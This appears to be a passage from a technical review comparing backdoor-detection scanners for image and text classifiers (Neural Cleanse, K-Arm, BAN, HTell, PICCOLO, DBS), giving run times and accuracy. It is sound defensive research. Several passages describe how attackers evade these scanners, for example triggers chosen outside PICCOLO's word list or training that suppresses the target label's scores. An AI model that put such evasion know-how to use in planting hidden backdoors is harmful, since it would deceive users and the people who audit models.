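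*SecurityNet* estimates that scanning a model for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, would take at least 100 times as long as its 13.4-minute CIFAR-10 scan, and calls this infeasible. A hundred times as long is about 22 hours, but this assumes that each label takes no longer than on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues measured about nine minutes for one run of Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model, and at that rate 1,000 labels would take more than six days. That is far too long for checking hundreds of downloaded models, though perhaps acceptable for a single model that will control something important.

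Even nine minutes of optimization does not guarantee a good trigger. In the eight ImageNet runs that Tao and colleagues report, the reconstructed triggers changed about half of the image's pixels and worked on only 42% of new images on average. Their optimizer took about half as long and found triggers that changed fewer than 1,000 pixels and worked on 62% of new images. The formula for x′ multiplies the mask by the pattern, which Tao and colleagues say often leaves the original optimizer stuck at a poor solution. A better optimizer shortens each run, but the scan still needs the same number of runs.

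The runs are independent, so a defender with eight processors could scan the YouTube model in about 40 minutes, though the total computation would stay the same.

### Stopping early on most labels

Wang and colleagues noticed that the optimizer finds a rough version of the trigger in the first few iterations and spends the rest refining it. For models with many labels, they therefore run a short optimization on every label and a full one only on the most suspicious labels.

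On the YouTube model, the shortcut ranks the labels by mask size after every iteration and picks out the 100 labels with the smallest masks. After about ten iterations, around 80 of the 100 labels stay in this group from one iteration to the next. The scanner ends the short runs once more than 50 labels have stayed in the group for ten iterations in a row. It then runs the full optimization on the 100 labels in the group and on another 100 chosen at random. The outlier test includes the random labels because the first 100 all have small masks, so a median taken from them alone would be too low and the backdoored label would stand out less.

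The short runs took 35 minutes and the full ones 44, for a total of 1.3 hours, compared with 5.2 for the full scan. The backdoored label's anomaly index barely changed, from 3.91 in the full scan to 3.92. The shortcut wrongly flagged 9 clean labels, compared with 23 in the full scan, possibly because the short runs had already discarded some borderline ones.

Some false positives are expected with so many labels. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would have norms low enough to give an index above 2. But the clean version of the same model had no such labels, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues do not consider the false positives a serious problem, because repairing all the flagged labels, including the wrongly flagged ones, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

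The shortcut works only if the backdoored label already has one of the smallest masks when the short runs end. On the YouTube model, that label's rank settled after about 12 iterations, but in later tests on other models, the shortcut sometimes discarded the backdoored label because of its early rank.

The full runs take 44 minutes however many labels there are, but the short runs cover every label, at about 1.6 seconds each. For a very large number of labels, the shortcut would therefore be at most about nine times as fast as the full scan, and its running time would still grow in proportion to the number of labels.

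### From 1,283 labels to every pair, and to a vocabulary

For label-specific backdoors, Wang and colleagues propose running one optimization per pair of labels, using only images of the victim class, and then applying the same outlier test to the norms. This worked on a digit model with a backdoor for one pair.

The next table applies the 14.6 seconds per run to larger searches. The last three rows are calculated rather than measured, and assume that every run takes as long as it did on the YouTube model.

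| Search | Full optimizations | Time on one Titan X | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,283 labels, with the shortcut | 200, plus 1,283 short runs | 1.3 hours | measured |
| 1,283 labels | 1,283 | 5.2 hours | measured |
| 256,000 labels | 256,000 | 43 days | calculated |
| All pairs of 1,283 labels | 1,644,806 | 278 days | calculated |
| All pairs of 256,000 labels | 65.5 billion | 30,000 years | calculated |

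Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor for pairs from N to log N, but they did not test one. If the logarithm is base 2, the factor for 1,283 labels would be about 10, and the search would take a little over two days instead of 278.

For a language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, 43 days is an optimistic estimate. The YouTube face network has only 160 neurons in its second-to-last layer, so its last layer has about 205,000 weights. With 256,000 labels, that layer would have 41 million weights, and each run would take longer. A language model also has far more weights in its other layers. The shortcut would reduce the 43 days to about five if it worked equally well with that many labels, but this estimate is also based on the run time of the small face network.

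## Spending less on unpromising labels: K-Arm and other shortcuts

Neural Cleanse's shortcut selects labels for full optimization early and permanently drops the rest. Shen and colleagues found that this early selection is often wrong. One TrojAI model in their tests had 14 labels and a universal backdoor. To stay within the competition's limit of 600 seconds per model, they ran ten optimization steps on every label and kept the five with the smallest triggers. The attacker's target label still had one of the larger triggers at that point, so the scan dropped it and missed the backdoor. Over the first four rounds of the competition, scans with this fixed pre-selection classified only about 58% of models correctly.

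K-Arm, the scanner that Shen and colleagues built instead, can change which candidate it works on as it runs. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem in decision theory, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, weighing the machine that has paid best so far against those that have barely been tried. In K-Arm, each candidate is an arm, and one play is a short burst of optimization on that candidate. A model with 23 classes has 23 arms for universal backdoors and 506 for label-specific ones. Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a TrojAI model of that size in 15 hours.

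### How K-Arm divides its time

K-Arm optimizes a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but in rounds. A round succeeds when the optimizer finds a trigger that sends at least 99% of the clean samples to the target and is smaller than the arm's previous trigger. It fails if ten passes through the samples produce no such trigger. Every arm first gets two warm-up rounds. After that, K-Arm plays one arm at a time and draws a random number between 0 and 1 before each round. If the number is below ε = 0.3, it picks an arm at random. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score:

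A = (|m₁| − |m|) / t + β / |m|

Here |m₁| is the norm of the arm's first working mask, |m| is the norm of its current one, t is the total time spent on the arm, and β is 100,000. The first term measures how fast the trigger has been shrinking and the second how small it is now. (The paper prints the two norms in the first term the other way round, which would penalise shrinking. Its text says that shrinking should count in an arm's favour, so this is presumably a slip.)

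Suppose arm P started with a mask of 6,000 and reached 3,000 in 20 seconds, while arm Q went from 1,200 to 1,000 in the same time. P scores 150 + 33 = 183 and Q scores 10 + 100 = 110, so K-Arm continues with P although its trigger is three times as large as Q's. Fixed pre-selection would have kept Q. If P then makes no progress for another 40 seconds, its score falls to 50 + 33 = 83, and K-Arm switches to Q. A clean label often gives a fairly small trigger early on and then stops improving, so its score falls and the true target can overtake it.

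The random picks matter less when there are many arms. The chance of picking a particular arm at random in a given round falls from 1.5% with 20 arms to about 0.06% with 529. In a large scan, a neglected arm is therefore picked again mainly because the leading arms stop making progress.

Shen and colleagues tracked the ranking of the true target in 100 backdoored models from each of the four competition rounds. After warm-up, the target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. With further optimization the share rose to around 90%, at a different speed in each set, and in the remaining 10% the target never reached first place. Shen and colleagues argue that a longer warm-up could not replace the further optimization, because no single number of warm-up rounds suits all four sets and running even 20 on every arm would take too long.

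K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. It then compares the smallest mask with a fixed limit, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. Neural Cleanse's outlier test would not work because it needs comparable norms for all labels, and K-Arm leaves most arms unfinished. The drawback of a fixed limit is that the right value depends on the kind of model, since mask sizes differ so much between kinds. Shen and colleagues tried out limits on 40 TrojAI models that they knew to be clean or backdoored, but a buyer with a single unfamiliar model has no such collection.

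### Screening labels by their scores

The warm-up still covers every arm, and a model with 1,000 classes has a million of them. K-Arm can remove most arms beforehand by checking how the model scores clean images. To plant a universal backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures from many classes, gives them the target label, and trains the model on them. The model learns to associate the target label partly with the pictures' ordinary content, so that label tends to get a fairly high score even on clean images.

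For universal backdoors, K-Arm keeps a label only if its score is among the top 25% of labels on at least 65% of the clean images. For label-specific backdoors, the target label must be in the top 25% on at least 90% of the victim class's images. On the ImageNet models, the universal test reduced the number of candidate labels from 1,000 to about 20.

The test needs one forward pass per clean image, and each pass gives the scores of all labels. With 20 images for each of 1,000 classes, that is 20,000 passes, a third of the 60,000 that 1,000 optimization steps on a single candidate would need. How much computation the test saves depends on the model. For each image, a quarter of the labels rank in the top quarter, so at most 25/65, or 38%, of the labels can meet the 65% requirement. On ImageNet only 2% did, but the share may be higher elsewhere.

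In one experiment, the scores were enough to find the backdoor without any optimization. The attack generated a different trigger for each image, so no single small trigger would stand out. With the requirement raised to 70% of images, pre-screening identified all eight backdoored models, four for CIFAR-10 and four for traffic signs, with no false alarms. An attacker who knows about pre-screening can train the model to give the target label low scores on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell to 40%, but the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 80% to 65.5%.

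### Telling planted triggers from natural features

A small trigger can exist in a clean model. Pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may make a classifier label them as dogs, because the nose is a real feature of dogs. In one clean TrojAI model, K-Arm found a small patch that caused the model to classify one artificial traffic sign as another. The patch resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse reported this model as backdoored.

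K-Arm's symmetry check relies on similar classes being easy to confuse in both directions. If a small patch turns cats into dogs, a similarly small one probably turns dogs into cats. A planted backdoor from class 13 to class 1 creates a shortcut in that direction only, so turning class 1 into class 13 still takes a large change. For each promising pair, K-Arm also optimizes the reverse pair, then ranks the pair by its forward score A divided by its reverse score. It does this only for label-specific backdoors, since a natural feature rarely works on images of every class. An attacker might defeat the check by choosing a target that already resembles the victim class.

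The check separates deliberate tampering from accident, but a model that nobody tampered with can still be dangerous. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and point out that an attacker could exploit them just like planted triggers. Shen and colleagues argue that natural features should not count against a model, because some misclassification of this kind is inevitable. That standard suits a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier is honest, but one worried about misuse may want to see the natural triggers too.

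### What K-Arm saved on the TrojAI models

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 models from the training sets of the first four rounds, using one Quadro RTX 6000 processor. One rival was ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a scanner from 2019 that selects suspicious neurons instead of labels. It raises the activation of internal neurons on clean images to find those that push many images to the same label, then reconstructs a trigger only for the top candidates (ten in this comparison). It can therefore miss the backdoor if its ranking is wrong. In one model, the neuron the backdoor used ranked 134th.

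Each cell below gives the average seconds per model, followed by the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the scanner ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 / 0.73 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Fixed pre-selection | 508 / 0.72 | 3,708 / 0.54 | 3,483 / 0.61 | 3,210 / 0.55 |
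| ABS | 543 / 0.70 | 1,527 / 0.57 | 1,435 / 0.56 | 525 / 0.55 |
| K-Arm | 276 / 0.90 | 1,957 / 0.77 | 1,740 / 0.80 | 1,624 / 0.81 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | not run | 141 / 0.76 | 166 / 0.79 | 111 / 0.79 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | not run | 341 / 0.89 | 291 / 0.91 | 204 / 0.89 |

The round 1 models have five labels, so Neural Cleanse took about 125 seconds on each. From round 2 on, scanners also had to check for label-specific backdoors. At 125 seconds per candidate, the 529 candidates of a 23-class model would take about 18 hours. Plain K-Arm brought the average down to about half an hour, still over the competition's limit. Pre-screening made it roughly 13 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. The symmetry check about doubled the time, because K-Arm has to run on each promising pair in both directions, but it raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

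Neural Cleanse was also less accurate than K-Arm, even though it searches every label. Shen and colleagues report 57% accuracy for it in rounds 2 to 4, against 79% for plain K-Arm. They must have measured this on a sample, since scanning 1,000 models at that speed would take a year. They attribute the gap to Neural Cleanse optimizing clean labels long after K-Arm would have stopped, and so finding small natural features that look like triggers. Some of the gap may instead come from how the two scanners decide whether a model has a backdoor. In round 1, where both could finish, Neural Cleanse applied its outlier test to only five norms, while K-Arm used a limit chosen on similar models.

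The tests on the competition's own server also included backdoors that rival methods could not handle, such as those triggered by photo filters. K-Arm took 201 to 290 seconds per model there and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in all four rounds. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in every round.

### ImageNet, and what still grows with the labels

The savings were larger on ImageNet models, which have 1,000 classes. Here each cell gives seconds per model and the share of correct answers.

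| Scanner | Universal backdoors | Label-specific backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 221,000 / 71% | over 1 million, unfinished |
| Fixed pre-selection | 43,000 / 64% | 171,000 / 54% |
| ABS | 4,900 / 100% | 389,000 / 100% |
| K-Arm | 19,000 / 88% | 86,000 / 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 224 / 100% | 2,000 / 85% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | not used | 4,000 / 100% |

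For universal backdoors, scan time fell from 61 hours to less than four minutes, a factor of nearly 1,000. Pre-screening reduced the number of arms by a factor of 50, so the remaining factor of 20 must come from spending less time on each arm. The perfect scores are limited evidence, because the universal test covered only 14 models and the label-specific test only 13.

Neural Cleanse was impractical for label-specific backdoors, because scanning 999,000 label pairs at 221 seconds each would take seven years. Plain K-Arm took 86,000 seconds, which is less than a tenth of a second per pair, so it can hardly have given every pair two full warm-up rounds.

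K-Arm's running time still depends on the number of labels. Pre-screening checks every label's score, and every arm that passes goes through the warm-up, which Shen and colleagues say takes most of the time when there are many arms. If 2% of labels always passed and each took 11 seconds, as on ImageNet, K-Arm would have about 5,100 arms left for a classifier with 256,000 labels and would take 16 hours. Neural Cleanse would take 1.8 years at its ImageNet speed. Both times are proportional to the number of labels. For label-specific backdoors, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of labels, so K-Arm's 2,000 seconds would become about four years.

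### Making each run cheaper

A scanner can also save time on the optimization itself. The faster optimizer by Tao and colleagues takes about four minutes per ImageNet run instead of nine. It gives every pixel two variables, one for brightening it and one for darkening it, and uses no separate mask. Each variable goes through a function that is almost flat at zero change and at the maximum, so the optimizer can leave a pixel completely unchanged, whereas Neural Cleanse tends to spread many faint changes over the image. When Tao and colleagues put their optimizer into K-Arm, K-Arm's accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by two percentage points.

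At 4.3 minutes per run, testing all 1,000 ImageNet labels takes three days instead of more than six, and testing all the pairs of labels takes eight years instead of 17.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reduces the number of optimization steps. Its optimizer raises the target's score relative to the strongest competing class and ignores the others, which speeds up convergence however many classes there are. One pass of 32 steps per class is enough to separate backdoored classes from clean ones, though the scanner still has to search every class.

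### One search for all targets

The loop over labels exists because the optimizer needs a target to aim at. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, replaced the target with a different goal. A universal trigger sends all images to the same label, so under the right trigger the model's outputs for any two images should be nearly identical. Their scanner looks for a trigger that minimizes

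loss = Σ ‖f(x′ⱼ) − f(x′ₖ)‖ + λ · |m|

where the sum runs over all pairs of clean images with the trigger added. No target appears in the formula, so a single optimization covers every label.

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, the scanner adds the trigger to clean images and calculates the entropy of the predicted labels, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of images that the model assigns to label i. The entropy is zero if all images get the same label and, for 43 traffic signs, 5.4 if the labels are evenly spread. The defender can calculate in advance the threshold below which the scanner flags a model, using the number of classes and an assumed success rate for the trigger. For 43 classes and a 99% success rate, the threshold is 0.135. Harikumar and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on each of two datasets. On the traffic signs, every backdoored model scored below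 0.02 and every clean one above 4.8, a far wider gap than Neural Cleanse's anomaly index gave.

The new scanner took about two hours to check ten traffic-sign models, compared with more than nine for Neural Cleanse, which makes it about 4.5 times as fast. Neural Cleanse ran 43 optimizations per model and the new scanner ran only one, so that one search took as long as nine or ten of Neural Cleanse's, possibly because it has to find the target as well as the trigger. The new scanner could be barely faster with ten labels, but 100 times as fast with 1,000 if the single search does not get harder.

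The method has a narrower scope than K-Arm. Harikumar and colleagues used small networks with two convolutional layers and square patches of at most 8 by 8 pixels. They found no patch that made a clean model give all images the same label, and the method's verdict depends on clean models having no such patch. However, the tests of Neural Cleanse showed that larger clean networks sometimes have such triggers. Label-specific backdoors are also difficult for the method because a clean model already gives the same label to most images of one victim class, so the scanner could satisfy the formula without any trigger.

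*Isolate Trigger* (2025) avoids this difficulty by pushing images away from their own class. Its fast stage, called Steps, records how many rounds of change an image needs before its label flips, and which label it flips to. Images affected by a backdoor flip sooner. For a model that recognises 83 celebrities, Steps took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse. On handwritten digits the times were 0.14 and 2.3 seconds. Steps was about 470 times faster on the face model, far more than the number of classes, so skipping the loop over classes cannot explain the whole saving.

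Steps does not produce an accurate trigger, so *Isolate Trigger* reconstructs one in a slower stage that compares the suspect model with a model trained on clean data. This stage took 541 seconds per image on the face model, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse. The scanner runs it only on images from classes that Steps has flagged, so reconstruction comes after the search for the target.

### Searching the model's internal features

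Other scanners look for the backdoor inside the network. A classifier turns an image into a list of internal features, and its last layers turn those features into scores for the labels. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTI-DBF, which divides the features into two groups. It learns a mask so that the model classifies clean images correctly when it uses only the features inside the mask, and incorrectly when it uses only those outside. If the model has a backdoor, the backdoor's features should be outside the mask. Learning the mask requires some clean images with correct labels, but no guess about the target label. To reconstruct the trigger, BTI-DBF then trains a second network to alter images so that the features outside the mask change as much as possible while those inside stay the same.

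In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the first step. The mask can include every feature, because that also makes the model correct on clean images. BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 models with a simple patch trigger and none of 20 with a faint image blended over the picture. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised these numbers to 18 and 20.

Their own scanner, BAN, adds another signal by slightly changing each neuron's weights to maximize the model's errors on clean images. A clean model's errors then spread across labels, whereas a backdoored model sends many images to the attacker's target. To strengthen this effect, BAN feeds only the features outside the mask to the altered model's last layer. It then checks whether the errors concentrate on one label. Because BAN identifies the target from these errors, it doesn't need to loop over labels.

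On CIFAR-10, BAN took 56 seconds per model and BTI-DBF took 77. FeatureRE, an earlier feature-based scanner that, unlike the other two, tests every label, took 298. Across three network architectures and five attacks, BAN correctly identified about 97% of models as clean or backdoored, the repaired BTI-DBF about 86% and Neural Cleanse about 61%. Neural Cleanse found at least 90% of the backdoors that used patches or blended images, but none of those whose trigger changes with the input. Speeding up its search for a fixed patch would not help it find them.

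BAN took 1,133 seconds on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, 20 times as long as on CIFAR-10. The subset also has 20 times as many labels, but the match is probably a coincidence, because its images are larger and the 1% of the training data that BAN uses contains more of them. Removing the loop over labels does not make a scan's running time constant, because datasets with more labels usually have larger images and need larger networks.

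The fastest scanner in this group, HTell by Yu and colleagues, runs only the classifier's last layers. It feeds them random numbers in place of an image's features and averages the resulting probabilities for each label. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that leads to the target label, so random features land there more often. If one label's average is above a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor. Yu and colleagues compared it with older scanners on an RTX 3090. Two of these, MM-BD and BARBIE, work without clean images but still run a gradient search for every class. MM-BD starts from random noise and looks for the largest lead each class can gain over the others, while BARBIE searches only the later part of the network.

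| Scanner | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | Traffic signs (43) | TinyImageNet (200) | Backdoors detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 377 s | 4,230 s | over 24 hours | 47% / 15% |
| BARBIE | 177 s | 3,626 s | 19,235 s | 88% / 59% |
| MM-BD | 16 s | 65 s | 1,810 s | 35% / 19% |
| HTell | 0.008 s | 0.013 s | 0.015 s | 99% / 2% |

The last column covers all the models in the comparison, including some for handwritten digits. Yu and colleagues shortened Neural Cleanse's search on the traffic signs and TinyImageNet by testing only the likely target label, so a full scan could take even longer than the time in the table. HTell's time barely increases with the number of labels, because one pass through the last layers gives every label's probability.

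These times don't include the preparation HTell needs. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of random numbers and the threshold for each network architecture. That is worthwhile for a website that checks thousands of uploaded models of familiar types, but not for a buyer with one unusual model. HTell also identifies only the suspected target, so the buyer gets no trigger to inspect or use to repair the model.

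## Text classifiers: the vocabulary enters on the input side

A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative has only two labels, so a scanner has few targets to test. Reconstructing the trigger is the difficult part, because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts.

A text classifier splits its input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and "way" is number 2126. The model looks this number up in a table to get the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. All later calculations use embeddings, and the last layers turn a single embedding for the whole text into a score for each label. Gradients can pass backwards through these calculations but not through the lookup, because number 2127 is a different token and there is nothing between it and 2126.

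A scanner could skip the lookup and optimize an embedding directly, as if it were a patch of pixels. *PICCOLO*, a 2022 paper by Liu, Shen and colleagues about a scanner of the same name, describes this failing on a sentiment classifier from round 6 of TrojAI whose trigger was the word "immensity". An optimized embedding changed the label of all 20 clean sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them. An embedding of 768 32-bit numbers can take 2^24,576 values, only about 30,000 of which belong to tokens. The model never encountered the others in training, so its behaviour on them is largely undefined. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that unrestricted optimization could change the labels of clean and backdoored models almost equally well, which would cause many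 false alarms.

### Searching over mixtures of tokens

GBDA, a method for attacking text classifiers that Liu and colleagues turned into a scanner, replaces the lookup with a multiplication. Each token becomes a vector t with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and its embedding is

e = t × M

where M is the lookup table. For a known token, t has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, so the result is the same as before. For an unknown trigger token, the entries can be any probabilities that add up to 1, and e is then a weighted average of all the embeddings in the table. The optimizer can now move probability gradually from one token to another. At the end, the scanner takes the most probable tokens and tests whether they work as a trigger.

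GBDA optimizes each position independently, so these tokens may not fit together. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". When GBDA searched for three tokens in a row, it found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on 70% of the sentences. No combination of the ten most probable tokens at each position did better, so GBDA missed the backdoor. The same three fragments had ended up with high probability at all three positions.

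### PICCOLO: whole words

PICCOLO searches over words instead. Its vector x has one entry for each of 7,000 common English words, and a fixed word-to-token matrix translates words into tokens:

e = x × (word-to-token matrix) × M

The longest word in the list has seven tokens, so PICCOLO gives every word seven positions and fills the unused ones with a padding token. When the optimizer raises the probability of "immensity", the probabilities of "im", "men" and "sity" rise together, each in its own position. In the example, this was enough to recover the trigger. Without the word list, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 test models fell from 91% to 82%.

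The entries of x should add up to 1, because otherwise the resulting embedding could be far larger than any real one. GBDA enforces this in every epoch (one pass through the clean sentences). Liu and colleagues found that this kept the true trigger words from reaching high probabilities, so PICCOLO only keeps each entry between 0 and 1 and rescales the whole vector every 30 epochs. In one model, the trigger was "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances", and "immune" stood out only with this delayed normalization. Normalizing in every epoch instead lowered PICCOLO's accuracy to 78%.

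### Recognising a trigger from one of its words

PICCOLO searches for two words at a time. It tests the 10 or 20 most likely candidates for each, singly and in pairs, and reports a backdoor if any word or pair changes the label of more than 90% of the clean sentences. This test can miss a longer trigger. One round 6 model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked reliably. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" was only 330th in PICCOLO's ranking. Trying every combination of three words from the top 330 would take about six million tests, even ignoring word order.

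PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to a candidate word. It inserts the word into half of a set of sentences, then trains a simple linear classifier to recognise those sentences from the embedding that the suspect model gives each whole sentence. The weights of this classifier, θ, indicate which of the embedding's dimensions record the word. PICCOLO then varies each dimension of some randomly generated embeddings and measures how much the target label's score changes relative to the victim label's. This gives an importance I for each dimension. The sum

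d = θ₁I₁ + θ₂I₂ + … 

over all dimensions is large if the dimensions that record the word also have a strong influence on the label. PICCOLO reports a backdoor if d is above 170. In the model with the seven-word trigger, d was 193 for "belief". In a clean model, the likeliest word was "ignite", and its highest value was 119.

The check does not require the complete trigger. Without the check, PICCOLO missed 95 of the 240 backdoored models in the round 6 test set, up from 27 with it. The check may also take more computation than the search. In a trial with 500 random words, Liu and colleagues used 2,000 sentences with each word and 2,000 without. With that many sentences, checking 20 words takes 42,000 forward passes if all the words share the unaltered sentences. One optimization run with 20 sentences and 100 epochs is equivalent to 6,000 forward passes.

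### DBS: lowering the temperature and raising it again

Shen, Liu and colleagues' scanner, DBS, searches over all 30,522 tokens of BERT and needs no word list. It controls how evenly the probability is spread with a parameter called the temperature, λ. If wⱼ is the weight that the optimizer has given to token j, the token's probability is

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ)

Suppose three tokens have weights 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. At 0.25, the first token has a probability of 98% and the others have almost none. At a high temperature, the optimizer makes steady progress but often ends with a mixture that matches no real token. A low temperature forces it to choose real tokens, but small changes in the weights then have abrupt effects, and the optimizer easily gets stuck on tokens that don't work.

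DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is small, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the weights to move the search elsewhere. A large loss means that the search is stuck in a local optimum, because a planted trigger must give a small loss at every temperature. Optimization problems usually provide no such way to distinguish a local optimum from the best solution.

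Both parts of the schedule matter. On sets where half the models had backdoors, only 56% to 58% of the alarms were correct when Shen and colleagues kept the temperature constant. Without the return to higher temperatures, DBS missed 20% to 30% of the backdoors instead of 5% to 15%. The reconstructed triggers also worked for repairing models. Retraining 20 backdoored sentiment models with them lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 5%, and accuracy on clean text from 90.9% to 89.2%.

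### Running times and accuracy

T-miner, a scanner from 2021, trains a second network instead of optimizing a trigger. This network learns to rewrite random strings of words, changing as little as possible, so that the suspect model gives them the target label. T-miner then tests the words that the network inserts most often. It needs no clean sentences, but it has to train a new network for every scan. On the "immensity" model, the network inserted words such as "minority" and "robbers", none of which worked on more than 30% of the inputs.

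The table shows the seconds per model that Liu and colleagues measured. DistilBERT, BERT and GPT are sentiment classifiers built on transformers, the network design of modern language models. The GRU models are much smaller networks of an older type. The last column gives the accuracy on the round 6 test models, except for T-miner, where it gives the accuracy on a random sample of 200.

| Scanner | DistilBERT | BERT | GPT | GRU | Accuracy, round 6 |
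|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 279 | 350 | 513 | 34 | 91% |
| GBDA | 281 | 480 | 415 | 32 | 70% |
| T-miner | 2,829 | 3,272 | 3,341 | 1,790 | 52% |

PICCOLO is about ten times as fast as T-miner on DistilBERT and BERT, 6.5 times as fast on GPT and over 50 times as fast on the GRU models. T-miner is 88% accurate on the GRU models but close to chance on transformers. GBDA takes about as long as PICCOLO but is less accurate.

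In Shen and colleagues' tests, DBS took 202 seconds per model on the same round 6 test set and reached 95%. A genetic algorithm, which recombines promising tokens without using gradients, took 1,736 seconds and reached 80%.

PICCOLO's accuracy was between 85% and 93% on the test models of rounds 5 to 7, depending on the round and the type of network. Round 7 used models that label the names of people and places in a text, and a scan took six to nine minutes. On the competition's server, PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96 in all three rounds, and it ranked first in rounds 6 and 7. Its round 5 entry also used a classifier that the team trained on models known to be clean or backdoored.

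Accuracy was lowest for long triggers. In round 5, PICCOLO detected 96% of the backdoors triggered by a single character but only 68% of those triggered by a phrase or sentence. It missed most of the models whose trigger was one particular 31-word sentence.

### A larger vocabulary makes a run wider

As with images, the number of labels determines how many optimizations the scanner runs. PICCOLO runs one for each label, then repeats it with the trigger at the other end of the text, because some TrojAI triggers work only in the first or second half. A two-label sentiment model therefore takes four runs. The vocabulary size determines how many numbers each run adjusts. DBS searches for ten trigger tokens at once, so a run on BERT adjusts 305,220 numbers, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, each run would adjust 2.56 million numbers,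 but DBS would need no more runs.

Mixing the embeddings adds little arithmetic. For ten trigger tokens, it takes about 0.5 billion operations with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and 4 billion with a vocabulary of 256,000. A forward pass over 20 reviews of 220 tokens each takes 440 billion operations in a classifier with 50 million weights, so even the larger vocabulary would add less than 1%.

Measured times suggest that the software in use is less efficient than this. Zeng, Chen and colleagues timed three scanners on one Nvidia RTX 3090 in their 2025 paper *CLIBE*. Their own scanner, also called CLIBE, changes the model's weights instead of searching for words, so its times show how much of a difference is unrelated to the vocabulary search. The times are in seconds per model.

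| Scanner | BERT, 2 labels | BERT, 4 labels | RoBERTa, 2 labels | RoBERTa, 4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 350 | 738 | 537 | 1,208 |
| DBS | 206 | 464 | 259 | 583 |
| CLIBE | 379 | 775 | 401 | 806 |

RoBERTa is similar to BERT, but its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is 65% larger. Scanning RoBERTa took 4% to 6% longer than scanning BERT with CLIBE, 26% longer with DBS and 53% to 64% longer with PICCOLO. A larger input vocabulary can therefore slow a scan noticeably, and PICCOLO's scan time grew almost in proportion to vocabulary size.

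Going from two labels to four increases the number of victim-target pairs from 2 to 12, but scan times only slightly more than double. All three scanners run most pairs only briefly. PICCOLO and DBS use K-Arm's method to select which pairs to keep running. CLIBE runs every pair for a quarter of its epochs and continues with the best three, which for 12 pairs adds up to about five full runs.

If DBS slowed down in proportion to the input vocabulary, scanning a two-label classifier with an input vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would take 29 minutes instead of 206 seconds. For a classifier with 256,000 labels, DBS would have to repeat its search for each label. At 103 seconds per label, that would take 305 days, even if the additional labels did not slow down each search.

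### The limits of a word list

Memory is a more immediate constraint for PICCOLO. Liu and colleagues also tried lists of 14,000 and 21,000 words but could not go further because their graphics processor did not have enough memory. The likely reason is the word-to-token matrix. For 21,000 words, seven positions and 30,522 tokens, it has about 4.5 billion entries, nearly all of them zeros, which take up 18 gigabytes if the program stores them all as 32-bit numbers. A program could instead multiply this matrix by the embedding table in advance and store only the seven embeddings for each word. This would take less than half a gigabyte for 21,000 words and about 5.5 gigabytes for 256,000, so the limit seems to come more from how PICCOLO is programmed than from the size of the vocabulary.

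An attacker who knows the list can choose a trigger that isn't on it. Liu and colleagues trained 80 backdoored models whose triggers were in the 14,000-word list but not the original 7,000-word list, and another 80 whose triggers were only in the 21,000-word list. The table gives the share of backdoors that PICCOLO detected.

| Words in PICCOLO's list | Triggers from the 14,000-word list | Triggers from the 21,000-word list |
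|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 58% | 53% |
| 14,000 | 83% | 52% |
| 21,000 | 85% | 87% |

PICCOLO still detected more than half of the backdoors whose triggers it could not reconstruct. False alarms cannot explain this, because it flagged only 7.5% of the clean models in round 6. Perhaps some words on its list share a fragment or a meaning with the trigger. A defender who does not want to depend on a word list can search over tokens, as DBS does.

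### Triggers without fixed words

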